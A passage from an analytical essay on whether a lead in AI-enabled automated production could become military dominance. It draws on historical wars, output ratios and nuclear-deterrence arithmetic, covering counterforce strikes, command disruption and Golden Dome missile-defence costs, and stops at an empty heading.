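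Militaries may take a long time to turn output into military power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that AI already plays a growing role in American intelligence analysis, but expects that extending it to physical systems such as autonomous drones will be harder. Scharre gives the older example of Britain, which was the first to develop aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

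### Why an industrial base may still matter most

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) expect general-purpose technologies like AI to favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Such technologies, which include electricity and computers, keep improving, come to be used almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies to be fully useful. Some other scholars expect them to spread quickly and narrow military gaps, because private firms develop them and the initial cost is fairly low.

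Their main case is electricity. Armed forces used it in many separate ways, including for radio, searchlights, submarine motors and aiming guns, and it also made weapons factories more productive. A country could copy one of these uses without being able to adopt the rest. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from taking full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

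Scharre's figures on drones support this argument, although he uses them to make a different one. The United States invented much of the drone technology, but it struggles to make cheap drones because the civilian industry they depend on is Chinese. If the same holds for robots, the country with the most gearbox makers and machine works would gain more military power from AI than the country with the best model.

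The theory also suggests that a leader's military power could lag behind its output, which is somewhat reassuring for a follower. Electricity took many decades to spread through armed forces. If AI takes even ten years, a leader whose output doubles every year could be producing a thousand times as much before its army has learned to use what its factories make. Automated factories would probably shorten the delay, but we can't tell from the case of electricity by how much.

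### Turning a lead in output into a lead in technology

A large economy could also aim for weapons so advanced that its rival could not match them with any number of its own. In their conversation for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's output could mean technology 30 years ahead, and that this would be enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure fits the recent doubling time of world output, if technology keeps advancing in step with output.

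The argument depends on what makes the economy larger. In Binder's central calculation, the leader could double its output in a year without inventing anything. China's manufacturing is already 1.7 times as large as America's. By the 30-year rule, its weapons should therefore be about 23 years ahead of America's, which is plainly wrong.

However, a larger economy can pay for more research, and AI could quickly turn that into a technological lead. Suppose AI lets B do ten years of today's research in one year, and A, with twice as many laboratories and test ranges, does twenty. A then gains ten years on B every year and is 30 years ahead after three. This assumes that twice the resources produce twice the progress, that B cannot copy the results, and that A can turn new designs into working weapons without long trials. If B can copy A's results as quickly as AI models have been copied so far,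 the lead will be much smaller.

A real lead of 30 years would be outside the evidence for Biddle's theory. According to Scharre, Biddle studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that the opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Skill may well decide wars between armies with similar weapons, but we can infer little from that about a war between 1990 tanks and 1960 tanks. The RAND researchers' ceiling of nine to one has the same weakness, since it comes from two aircraft of the same war.

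Gaining a military advantage through better technology requires less factory output than gaining one through greater numbers. If AI research gave party A a 30-year technical lead, A might need only a modest industry to build the new weapons. But if progress requires many prototypes and tests, the larger industrial base would matter from the start.

### Whether cheap drones help the weak

Scharre argues in Foreign Affairs that technology increasingly favours weaker states, because drones are cheap and AI spreads fast. Ukraine used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. According to the essay, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in the 2026 conflict. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and when Scharre wrote, its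 government remained in power and controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

Iran's Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or perhaps only $7,000, while a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs $4 million. Even at the higher drone price, the defender spends over a hundred times as much as the attacker. A country with four times its rival's output could not afford many such exchanges.

But this advantage may not last. Scharre notes that a newer American interceptor, the Merops, costs around $15,000, less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed. The United States has also copied the Shahed and, according to *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), used its version, the LUCAS, in the first strikes on Iran. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (2026), Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues think cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power with larger forces, so the weaker side that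 benefits could also be a large country.

The Hoover Institution disputes how much the drones achieved. Iran caused some spectacular and costly damage, but American aircraft did far more to reduce their enemy's arsenal, because only large aircraft, carriers and air bases can deliver heavy loads over long distances day after day. Cheap drones seem to be much better at denying an enemy its aims than at conquering anyone, which could be enough for a country that only wants to avoid domination.

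Today's drones help the weak partly because rich countries are bad at making cheap things in large numbers. Automated production would make A very good at it. If both sides relied on swarms of expendable machines, the outcome would depend on who could replace them faster, and A could also keep up its strikes for years without running short of pilots or bombs. B would do best to stay on the defensive, hide its launchers and have its own supply of parts. Scharre points out that even American-made drones often use Chinese components, and a weak state that bought its motors and chips from A would lose that supply when the war began.

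## What industrial superiority achieved in past wars

Several parts of the argument so far rest on models of hypothetical contests. Past wars provide evidence of what richer, more industrial countries could do to poorer ones.

### How often the stronger side won

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft counted 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 per cent of them, and its share of wins rose over time.

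| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Arreguin-Toft measures strength by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and includes a war if that side is still at least five times as strong. A war would therefore qualify if the stronger side had only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent. The measure also leaves out economic output, so his results are better evidence about large countries fighting small ones than about rich countries fighting poor ones.

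Arreguin-Toft attributes the upsets to strategy. When both sides fight in a similar way, the stronger one usually wins. When the weaker side answers a conventional attack with guerrilla warfare, its chances improve. Andrew Mack had earlier attributed such upsets to the weaker side having more at stake. Arreguin-Toft accepts that this can explain why strong countries lose, but not why they lose more often than they used to.

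In *The Power of Nations*, Michael Beckley argues that population and gross domestic product (GDP) are misleading measures of power because they count a country's assets but not its liabilities. A large, poor country may use most of its output to feed and police its own people. The same objection applies to the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's population, city-dwellers, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. As a simple alternative, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head and finds that the product predicts the winners of wars and disputes better than GDP or CINC.

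The war between China and Japan that began in 1937 illustrates the difference. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) estimates that China had about three times the population of Japan and its colonies and 1.4 times their GDP, but less than half their income per head. Beckley's measure therefore puts Japan ahead by about 1.6 to one. Japan did win most of the battles, and the Chinese economy disintegrated, but China was too big for Japan to conquer completely.

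In earlier work summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley found that democracy and Western culture no longer explained differences in military power once he controlled for GDP per head. If anything, democracy seemed to make countries weaker. He treats the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception.

Beckley's measure multiplies total output by output per head, so it would magnify a lead in automated production. If A and B have equal populations and A produces four times as much, A would count as 16 times as powerful. But the measure works partly because rich countries have had better-educated people and better-run governments. Robots could raise output per head without improving either, so the measure might no longer work.

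Data on wars also leave out many of the stronger side's easiest successes. A government that expects to lose will often give in before any fighting, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938 when it surrendered its border regions to Germany. American warships pressured Japan to open its ports in 1854 without a battle. Arreguin-Toft counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so his figures omit successes like these.

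Famous wars are an even worse sample. People remember Vietnam because the result was surprising and have forgotten most of the colonial campaigns that went as expected. Someone who wants to show that industry wins wars will choose the Second World War instead. A few famous cases can show how industrial superiority worked or why it failed, but not how often each happened.

### Seven wars with different results

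| War | Ratio of output | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against China, 1839–42 | 1 to 6 | 3 years | Britain gained Hong Kong and access to five ports |
| Allies against Central Powers, 1914–18 | 2.9 to 1, later 4.6 to 1 | 4 years | Allies won |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | over 50 to 1 | 7 months | Italy conquered Ethiopia but lost it in 1941 |
| Allies against Axis, 1939–45 | 2 to 1 in 1941, 5 to 1 in 1945 | under 4 years after American entry | Germany and Japan surrendered |
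| United States against North Vietnam, 1965–73 | about 100 to 1 | 8 years | United States withdrew, and its ally fell in 1975 |
| United States against Iraq, 1991 | over 100 to 1 | 6 weeks | American-led coalition freed Kuwait, but Iraq's government survived |
| United States against the Taliban, 2001–21 | about 1,000 to 1 | 2 months to take the cities | Taliban returned to power after 20 years |

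The First World War ratios come from *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) and use 1913 output. Those for the Second World War and Ethiopia come from Harrison's earlier study, and the Ethiopian ratio includes Libya's output. The rest are rough calculations from Maddison's estimates and recent national accounts. They compare only the main opponents, although North Vietnam depended on Soviet and Chinese supplies. The Vietnamese figure includes South Vietnam's output, so it understates the American lead over the North.

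### The Second World War

When the war began in 1939, Britain and France together produced about 1.2 times as much as Germany and Austria, not counting their empires, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Harrison argues that superior resources need time to take effect. German and Japanese leaders relied on surprise and the quality of their forces to win before that happened, and they came close. The German advance stalled outside Moscow in December 1941, the same month Japan brought the United States into the war.

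| Year | Allied GDP relative to Axis GDP | Soviet GDP relative to German GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The Allied column includes the United States and the Soviet Union in every year, although neither was at war with Germany in 1940. The ratio rose partly because American output grew and partly because the Axis lost Italy in 1943 and began to collapse in 1944. Over the whole war, the Allies' lead in most major weapons was larger than their 1942 lead in output.

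| Wartime total | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major warships | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |
| Machine guns | 4.8 million | 1.6 million | 2.9 |
| Soldiers' years of service | 106 million | 77 million | 1.4 |

Harrison attributes much of the Allies' lead to mass production. Allied factories made a few standard designs from interchangeable parts, using workers with little training. German industry long relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product, which meant high costs and short production runs. The lead did not come from greater effort, since the war effort at its peak took about 45 per cent of national income in the United States, compared with at least 70 per cent in Germany and 76 per cent in Japan.

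A country with a smaller economy can produce more weapons than its enemy. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only 0.7 times the size of Germany's, and both countries devoted a little over 60 per cent of national income to the war. Yet the Soviet Union built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year, against Germany's 6,200, and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. American and British aid helped, as did the Soviet decision to concentrate on weapons for the land war while Germany was also building submarines and defending itself against bombers.

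### What decided it

Harrison believes that the quantity of Allied weapons decided the war. The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien instead emphasizes how the Allies destroyed Axis weapons. He argues that air and sea power destroyed over half of Axis equipment before it reached the battlefield, and that land battles such as Stalingrad and Kursk did not win the war. This contradicts the view that the Eastern Front decided the outcome, which Harrison's *World War II* (2015) calls the established view.

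The numbers for Kursk support O'Brien. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Germany lost about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten most intense days of the battle. It built more than 12,000 in 1943, so it could replace those losses in less than two weeks. Tanks were also a small part of Axis production. O'Brien points out in VoxEU that Japan put about as much steel into warships and merchant ships as the Soviet Union put into tanks.

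Bombing did not stop production, however. By Harrison's figures, Germany made 11,600 combat aircraft in 1942 and 34,100 in 1944, when the bombing was much heavier. Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* gives one reason, from the economist Mançur Olson. He concluded that an industrial economy has essential uses but no essential goods, and that it can usually serve those uses in some other way. If he was right, a rival could not count on crippling A's industry by destroying a few kinds of factory, though automated industry may have fewer substitutes for advanced chips.

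O'Brien's case is stronger on what happened to aircraft after they left the factory. Times Higher Education's *How the War Was Won* notes that by 1944 Germany had to use nearly all its effective aircraft against British and American bombers, which left its armies in the east without air cover. But the Allies could force Germany to do this only because they had built enormous fleets of bombers, escorts and ships. Production therefore still mattered under O'Brien's argument, which changes only which kind mattered most.

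Fighting skill also mattered, but it mainly delayed the result. Harrison thinks German and Japanese forces would have kept winning if numbers had been equal. The British and Americans therefore built up a three-to-one advantage over the forces facing them before invading France. He also argues in *Why the Rich Won* that differences in morale tended to disappear, because armies usually fought harder after a defeat. One bad decision could ruin a poorer side, while a richer side could survive its mistakes and learn from them.

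### China and the colonial wars

The First Opium War is a problem for any theory that predicts who wins wars from total output. By Maddison's estimates for 1820, China's economy was more than six times as large as Britain's. Even multiplying GDP by GDP per head, which favors the richer country, would put China ahead by about two to one. But Britain won in three years with a force of about 20,000 at its peak, including many Indian soldiers.

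In the First Opium War, Britain's advantage over China was its ships and guns. The iron steamship *Nemesis* could travel up shallow rivers and tow sailing ships into position when there was no wind. In 1842 the British fleet went up the Yangtze and seized Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government then accepted Britain's terms. China had far more soldiers, but it could not move them along the coast as fast as Britain could move its ships.

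The British also had modest aims. They wanted trade, money and a harbour, and made no attempt to govern China. In the second war, British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, while the Chinese government was also fighting a huge rebellion. They burnt the emperor's Summer Palace, imposed a new treaty and left.

Where Europeans did govern, they usually relied on local people. The East India Company took over Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century, before British industry had any great lead. It fought mostly with Indian soldiers and paid them from Indian taxes. On the eve of the rebellion of 1857, more than four-fifths of the soldiers in British India were Indian. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 of Britain's opponents, while the winning army lost about 50 men. About two-thirds of that army was Egyptian or Sudanese.

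Less industrialized countries could sometimes buy modern weapons from industrial ones. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from Europeans and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months. Italy never fully controlled the countryside, and British forces and Ethiopian fighters drove it out in 1941.

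Poor colonies added less to a great power's strength than their size suggests. Harrison estimates that before the First World War, Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had eight times Britain's population and roughly the same total income. Britain could use little of that income to fight Germany, because the colonies were far away and hard to tax, and their people needed most of it to survive.

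### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States dropped more than seven million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, over twice as much as the Allies dropped in the Second World War. About 58,000 American troops died. The war cost a little over 2 per cent of American output in its most expensive year, so the United States could have spent far more.

More bombing would probably not have helped much. North Vietnam was a farming country with few factories to destroy, and its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. An American invasion of the North might have cut off the supplies, but it could have brought China into the war, as happened in Korea in 1950. American leaders were not willing to risk that for South Vietnam.

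Afghanistan was a clearer test, because no superpower was supplying the Taliban. American aircraft and special forces, together with Afghan allies, drove them from the cities in about two months. Arreguin-Toft contrasted this quick victory with the Soviet Union's defeat there after a decade of war. But the Taliban returned to Kabul in August 2021, so anyone updating his data might now count the American war as a win for the weaker side.

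The United States spent around $2.3 trillion on the twenty-year war in Afghanistan, an average of less than 1 per cent of its annual output. It could defeat any force the Taliban assembled in the open, but it could not build a government that enough Afghans would fight for, and it was not willing to police the country indefinitely. The Taliban also had refuges in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

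### The Gulf War

The Gulf War of 1991 is often used to show what better technology can do. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, and the coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including in guided bombs, sensors and night sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect.

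Stephen Biddle offered a different explanation in 1996. Iraqi units had left their tanks behind loose heaps of sand that did not stop shells, and many had failed to post sentries. American crews with advanced sights could exploit these mistakes to an extreme degree. Biddle pointed out that US Marines with much older tanks also suffered very few losses. In simulations of one of the main tank battles, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis had avoided their mistakes or the Americans had lacked some of their technology.

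If Biddle is right, the loss ratio of about 100 tanks to one shows what better technology can do to an unskilled army, not to a competent one. His explanation fits the tank battles better than the air war, in which Iraq had little chance to use ground tactics well. The coalition had also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its main ground attack. Iraq had let the coalition assemble its army in Saudi Arabia for months, which a more capable opponent might not allow.

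The victory achieved less than one might expect from the loss figures. The coalition's aim was to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought insurgents for years. Its lead over the Iraqi army was overwhelming in both wars, but in 2003 it was trying to replace the government.

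### Why Britain and the United States did not rule the world

Around 1860 Britain produced about half of the world's iron and coal. Its share of world manufacturing as a whole was smaller, at about 23 per cent in 1880 according to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Britain dominated the oceans, but France, Russia and Prussia had larger armies. Even with far more money, Britain could not have conquered Europe without first raising an army as large as theirs.

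Britain could have raised a much larger army than it did, as it showed in the First World War. But Parliament had little reason to pay for one in peacetime, since British firms could sell to most of the world without Britain ruling it. Britain therefore lacked the ability to rule the world and had little desire to gain that ability.

The United States was in a far stronger position after 1945, when it made about half of the world's manufactured goods. By Harrison's figures, its GDP in 1945 was about 4.3 times the Soviet Union's, which is close to the four-to-one lead that A has over B in the earlier example. It was also slightly more than the combined GDP of Britain, the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Germany, Austria and Japan.

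The most obvious reason the United States did not try to dominate everyone is that it lacked the will. Its soldiers wanted to go home, and in January 1946 some of those overseas protested that demobilisation was too slow. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

Another reason would have been that a war against the Soviet Union might have killed millions of people just after the deadliest war in history. The Soviet Union had more than 12 million people in its armed forces in 1945, and they occupied half of Europe. It is unclear whether the United States could have won and then governed so large a country, because it never tried.

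The United States still gained a great deal from its lead. It occupied Japan and part of Germany, acquired bases around the world and shaped the rules of international trade. But it also helped its allies and former enemies recover, partly because it wanted them on its side against the Soviet Union. Between 1950 and 1973, Germany's income per head rose from 45 to 79 per cent of the American level, and Japan's rose from 20 to 66 per cent. A leading power that wants strong allies may have to give up part of its economic lead.

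### What automated production would change

The ratios in the two world wars were mostly between two and five to one. A large head start in automated production could raise the ratio to 16 to one or more. Such gaps between industrial countries have been rare, but the lopsided wars in the table suggest that a gap this large would shorten the fighting. Italy, and later the United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, defeated the opposing armies within months. However, those opponents could not make modern tanks or aircraft, whereas an industrial country that was far behind could still make many weapons.

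With automated industry, the balance could also change much faster during a war. American GDP grew by 59 per cent between 1940 and 1944, a doubling time of about six years. Binder's central growth rate for automated industry is nearly seven times as fast. If Allied output had doubled every year from December 1941 and Axis output had stayed constant, the Allied lead would have grown from two to one to about 25 to one by August 1945. Faster growth would leave the weaker side less time to win by skill and surprise, as Germany and Japan nearly did.

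Labour limited every war effort in the past. By 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million people in uniform, probably over a third of their prewar population of working-age men. Poor countries reached the limit sooner because they needed most of their workers on farms. If machines could grow the food, make the weapons and do the fighting, a country could devote a larger share of its output to war for longer. This would favour A as long as B still depended on human workers, but the advantage would shrink once B had automated too.

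Automation might make the greatest difference in occupying a hostile country. A common rule of thumb is that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. For Afghanistan in 2010, that would have meant well over half a million. The American-led coalition had about 130,000 troops there at its peak, along with Afghan forces of very uneven quality. For a country of 1.4 billion people, the rule implies 28 million. No army has ever been that large, but Binder's model of the American build-out reaches hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year.

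Strong countries have often given up wars like those in Vietnam and Afghanistan because they were losing more lives than the war seemed to be worth. Robots would not tire of an occupation, and losing them would not turn voters against it, so these defeats are weaker evidence of how an occupier with robots would fare. Robots could also replace the local soldiers on whom colonial powers depended, who sometimes rebelled. But the occupier would still need to know whom to arrest, and if it could not tell insurgents from other people, it might make enemies faster than it caught them. This would be less of an obstacle for a government willing to imprison or kill on a large scale.

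Automation could also reduce the reward for conquest. The countries that Nazi Germany occupied together had economies about twice the size of its own, but they supplied less than 30 per cent of Germany's war spending, according to Broadberry and Harrison's book. Germany got much more from rich countries such as France, where it took over working industries and administrations, than from the poor regions of the east. A country with automated factories would have even less use for conquered workers. It might still want land or minerals, or want to end a rival's weapons programme, which it could try to do without governing the rival's people.

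The United States could not have kept 12 million soldiers abroad after 1945 against their wishes. A government with an automated army would not need soldiers' consent, although voters in a democracy could still remove it. Past leaders' restraint is therefore weak evidence that future leaders would hold back.

None of the governments defeated in these wars could have answered an invasion by destroying the invader's cities with nuclear weapons, and no amount of automation changes that.

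## Whether mass production could overcome nuclear deterrence

Suppose A, the leader in automated production, makes a hundred times as many drones and tanks as B and could reach B's capital in a week. If B can still destroy A's ten largest cities, A has a strong reason not to invade. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a present-day example in *The Manhattan Trap*: the United States might win an all-out war with China, but it is not willing to lose a major city in the process.

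### What a small arsenal can protect

To deter A in this way, B needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It depends on how many weapons would survive and reach their targets, so a poor country can have it while a rich one lacks it. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries that move between hiding places.

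SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles and available for use.

| Country | Warheads available for use |
|---|---|
| Russia and the United States | about 4,000 each |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
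| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

The figures for India and Pakistan are SIPRI's, as given in Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). Those for France, Britain and Israel are SIPRI's estimates from a year earlier. China's arsenal is growing fastest, but even with 1,000 warheads it would have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States.

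Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, both associated with the Carnegie Endowment, argue in an interview for 80,000 Hours that AI may bring very significant economic and military advantages, but that these will not necessarily let one state completely dominate others while nuclear deterrence lasts. As Rodriguez, their interviewer, summarises it, AI's "ability to confer total geopolitical dominance will remain limited" if states keep a secure second strike. If AI did undermine deterrence, they think it could give one state unrivalled power to threaten and coerce others.

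They argue that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has had little success in forcing Russia or North Korea to give way on matters they consider vital.

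A thousandfold lead is about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, a head start of a few years would give A a smaller lead than that. But North Korea is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems, because it was already hard to coerce before its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery could shell Seoul, and China did not want it to collapse.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike. A could destroy B's weapons before B launches them, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles after launch. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds a fourth, which is to shelter A's population so well that retaliation would no longer deter A.

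### Destroying the weapons first

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces a counterforce strike. Missile silos don't move, so A would know where they are, but B might launch its missiles on warning, before A's weapons arrived. Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to eliminate because A would have to find them all and destroy them at nearly the same time.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the main obstacle to overcoming nuclear deterrence has been cost, not physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without better robots. A could then afford large constellations of radar satellites and fleets of underwater drones to search for B's forces.

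Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a less than tenfold saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all this work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper as their makers automate too, but automated factories would make the tenfold figure much more plausible.

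Even with more sensors, A could not be certain of finding all of B's submarines and launchers. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and the search area is tens of millions of square miles. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they could sabotage A's sensors. They can also play recordings of submarine noise underwater, hang netting over roads and build dummy launchers. B could afford most of these measures with a much smaller economy than A's. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

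Suppose B has 100 mobile launchers and six submarines at sea, and A has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance that A destroys all 106 is only about 34 per cent. Even if A's chance against each were 99.9 per cent, at least one would survive about one time in ten. If the survivor were a submarine, it could carry as many as 200 warheads.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was much better at tracking submarines than the Soviet Navy was. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, the US Navy could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

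Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice if A covered the oceans with sensors, and would have time to respond. They might not notice if A's AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that A already collects. Better analysis is therefore the method most likely to surprise B, and it needs the fewest factories.

Other nuclear powers have kept adapting as the threat to their forces changed. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. China has since loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields.

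Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike would have to destroy to be worthwhile. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly useless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, A's extra output could be useful long before it made A safe from retaliation. How much damage A's leaders would accept is a political question, however good A's sensors are.

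### Disabling command

B's leaders must be able to learn of an attack and order a response. The United States does this with a network of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. A large arms industry could give A more weapons against satellites and mobile command posts. These weapons would help less against the deepest bunkers, which lie some 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit.

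A cyberattack is more plausible, but it would depend on the quality of A's AI more than on its factories. B would use AI to defend its networks, and A could not test its malware on them without risking discovery. Pimpale thinks A is unlikely to take over B's warning systems outright, although AI might find flaws that A could use to confuse or delay them. Delaying them would be useful mainly if A could destroy B's weapons in the meantime.

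Cutting off B's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Millions of interceptors

Mass production would seem to help most with missile defence. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines "millions of missile interceptors" and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

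Mass production could plausibly supply a thousand interceptors for every deployed nuclear warhead. Countries had about 4,000 warheads deployed in January 2026, so this would take about four million interceptors, far fewer than the tens of millions of cars the world already makes each year.

Suppose B launches 1,500 warheads, and A can make 11 attempts to intercept each one, with a 50 per cent chance of success each time. If the attempts are independent, a warhead survives all 11 with a probability of 1 in 2,048. The average number that get through is

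1,500 × 0.5¹¹ ≈ 0.7

There is still about an even chance that at least one warhead gets through, but A can reduce this by building more interceptors. With 18 attempts per warhead, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Under these assumptions, Aschenbrenner is right that a large enough industry could outbuild any missile force.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole defence fails together. A software error might send every interceptor to the wrong place, or B might have a decoy that fools them all. The average becomes

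0.05 × 1,500 + 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 75

The average combines two very different outcomes: a 95% chance that A loses at most a city or two, and a 5% chance that all 1,500 warheads arrive. Doubling the number of interceptors would hardly change the average, because a flaw that disables 16,500 interceptors of the same design would also disable 33,000.

A could use its output to build several different defences instead. If it had two, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing completely, and the failures were independent, both would fail only one time in 400. The average number of warheads getting through would fall to about four, and a third such defence would bring it below one. This is a real advantage of a large economy. However, the defences might share an early-warning network or AI, in which case one error could affect them all, and A might not discover this until the attack.

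Testing could not rule out such a flaw. To keep the average below one warhead, the chance of a complete failure would have to be less than 1 in 1,500. A would need about 4,500 full-scale tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that. It could run as many simulations as it liked and shoot at its own missiles, but it would have to guess at B's secret decoys and tactics. Winter-Levy adds that B could stage misleading missile tests so that A's AI learned the wrong lessons.

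### What missile defence costs now

Several recent estimates cover Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025. The most expensive part would be interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. At that stage a missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors, which aim at warheads later in flight. Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) explains that light decoys in space follow the same path as the real warheads.

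The difficulty is that satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are on the wrong side of the world when a missile takes off. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate how many the United States would need in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Their model amounts to the formula

N = 4mR² sin L / (r + vt)²

Here *m* is the number of missiles B launches at once, *R* is the Earth's radius, and *L* is the highest latitude the system must cover. The radius of the launch area is *r*, the interceptors' speed is *v*, and the time they have to reach the missile is *t*. The table assumes an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second and a decision to fire within 30 seconds.

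| Threat | Engine burn | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Replacement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean missiles of a hypothetical fast type | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 missiles from one Chinese silo field | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 34 heavy Russian missiles | 245 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

The Russian case looks cheap because it allows another 100 seconds to intercept the missiles after their engines stop, by which time they would have released most of their warheads. All three cases provide only one interceptor per missile, with no spare if it misses. The satellites would last about five years.

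The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates a much higher cost in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a full system. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that $743 billion of this would pay for 7,800 space-based interceptors, which together could engage only ten missiles at once. Russia or China could overwhelm the system with existing forces.

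General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, disputes such estimates, saying that outside groups take the cost of an old system and multiply it (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). But in a statement quoted by The Cipher Brief, he said that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons is economically untenable in the long term. Defense One (2026) reports that he will not put the space-based interceptors into production if they are unaffordable.

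Guetlein's objection would be much stronger if automated factories existed. CBO assumes that each satellite costs $22 million, while Stein and colleagues use a deliberately optimistic $1.3 million, plus about $3 million for launch. If A could build their interceptor at that price and launch it for the $500 per kilogram that CBO assumes, the constellation against the Chinese silo field would cost about $45 billion. Replacing a fifth of it every year would be a minor expense for an economy that doubled annually.

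### How the other side could reply

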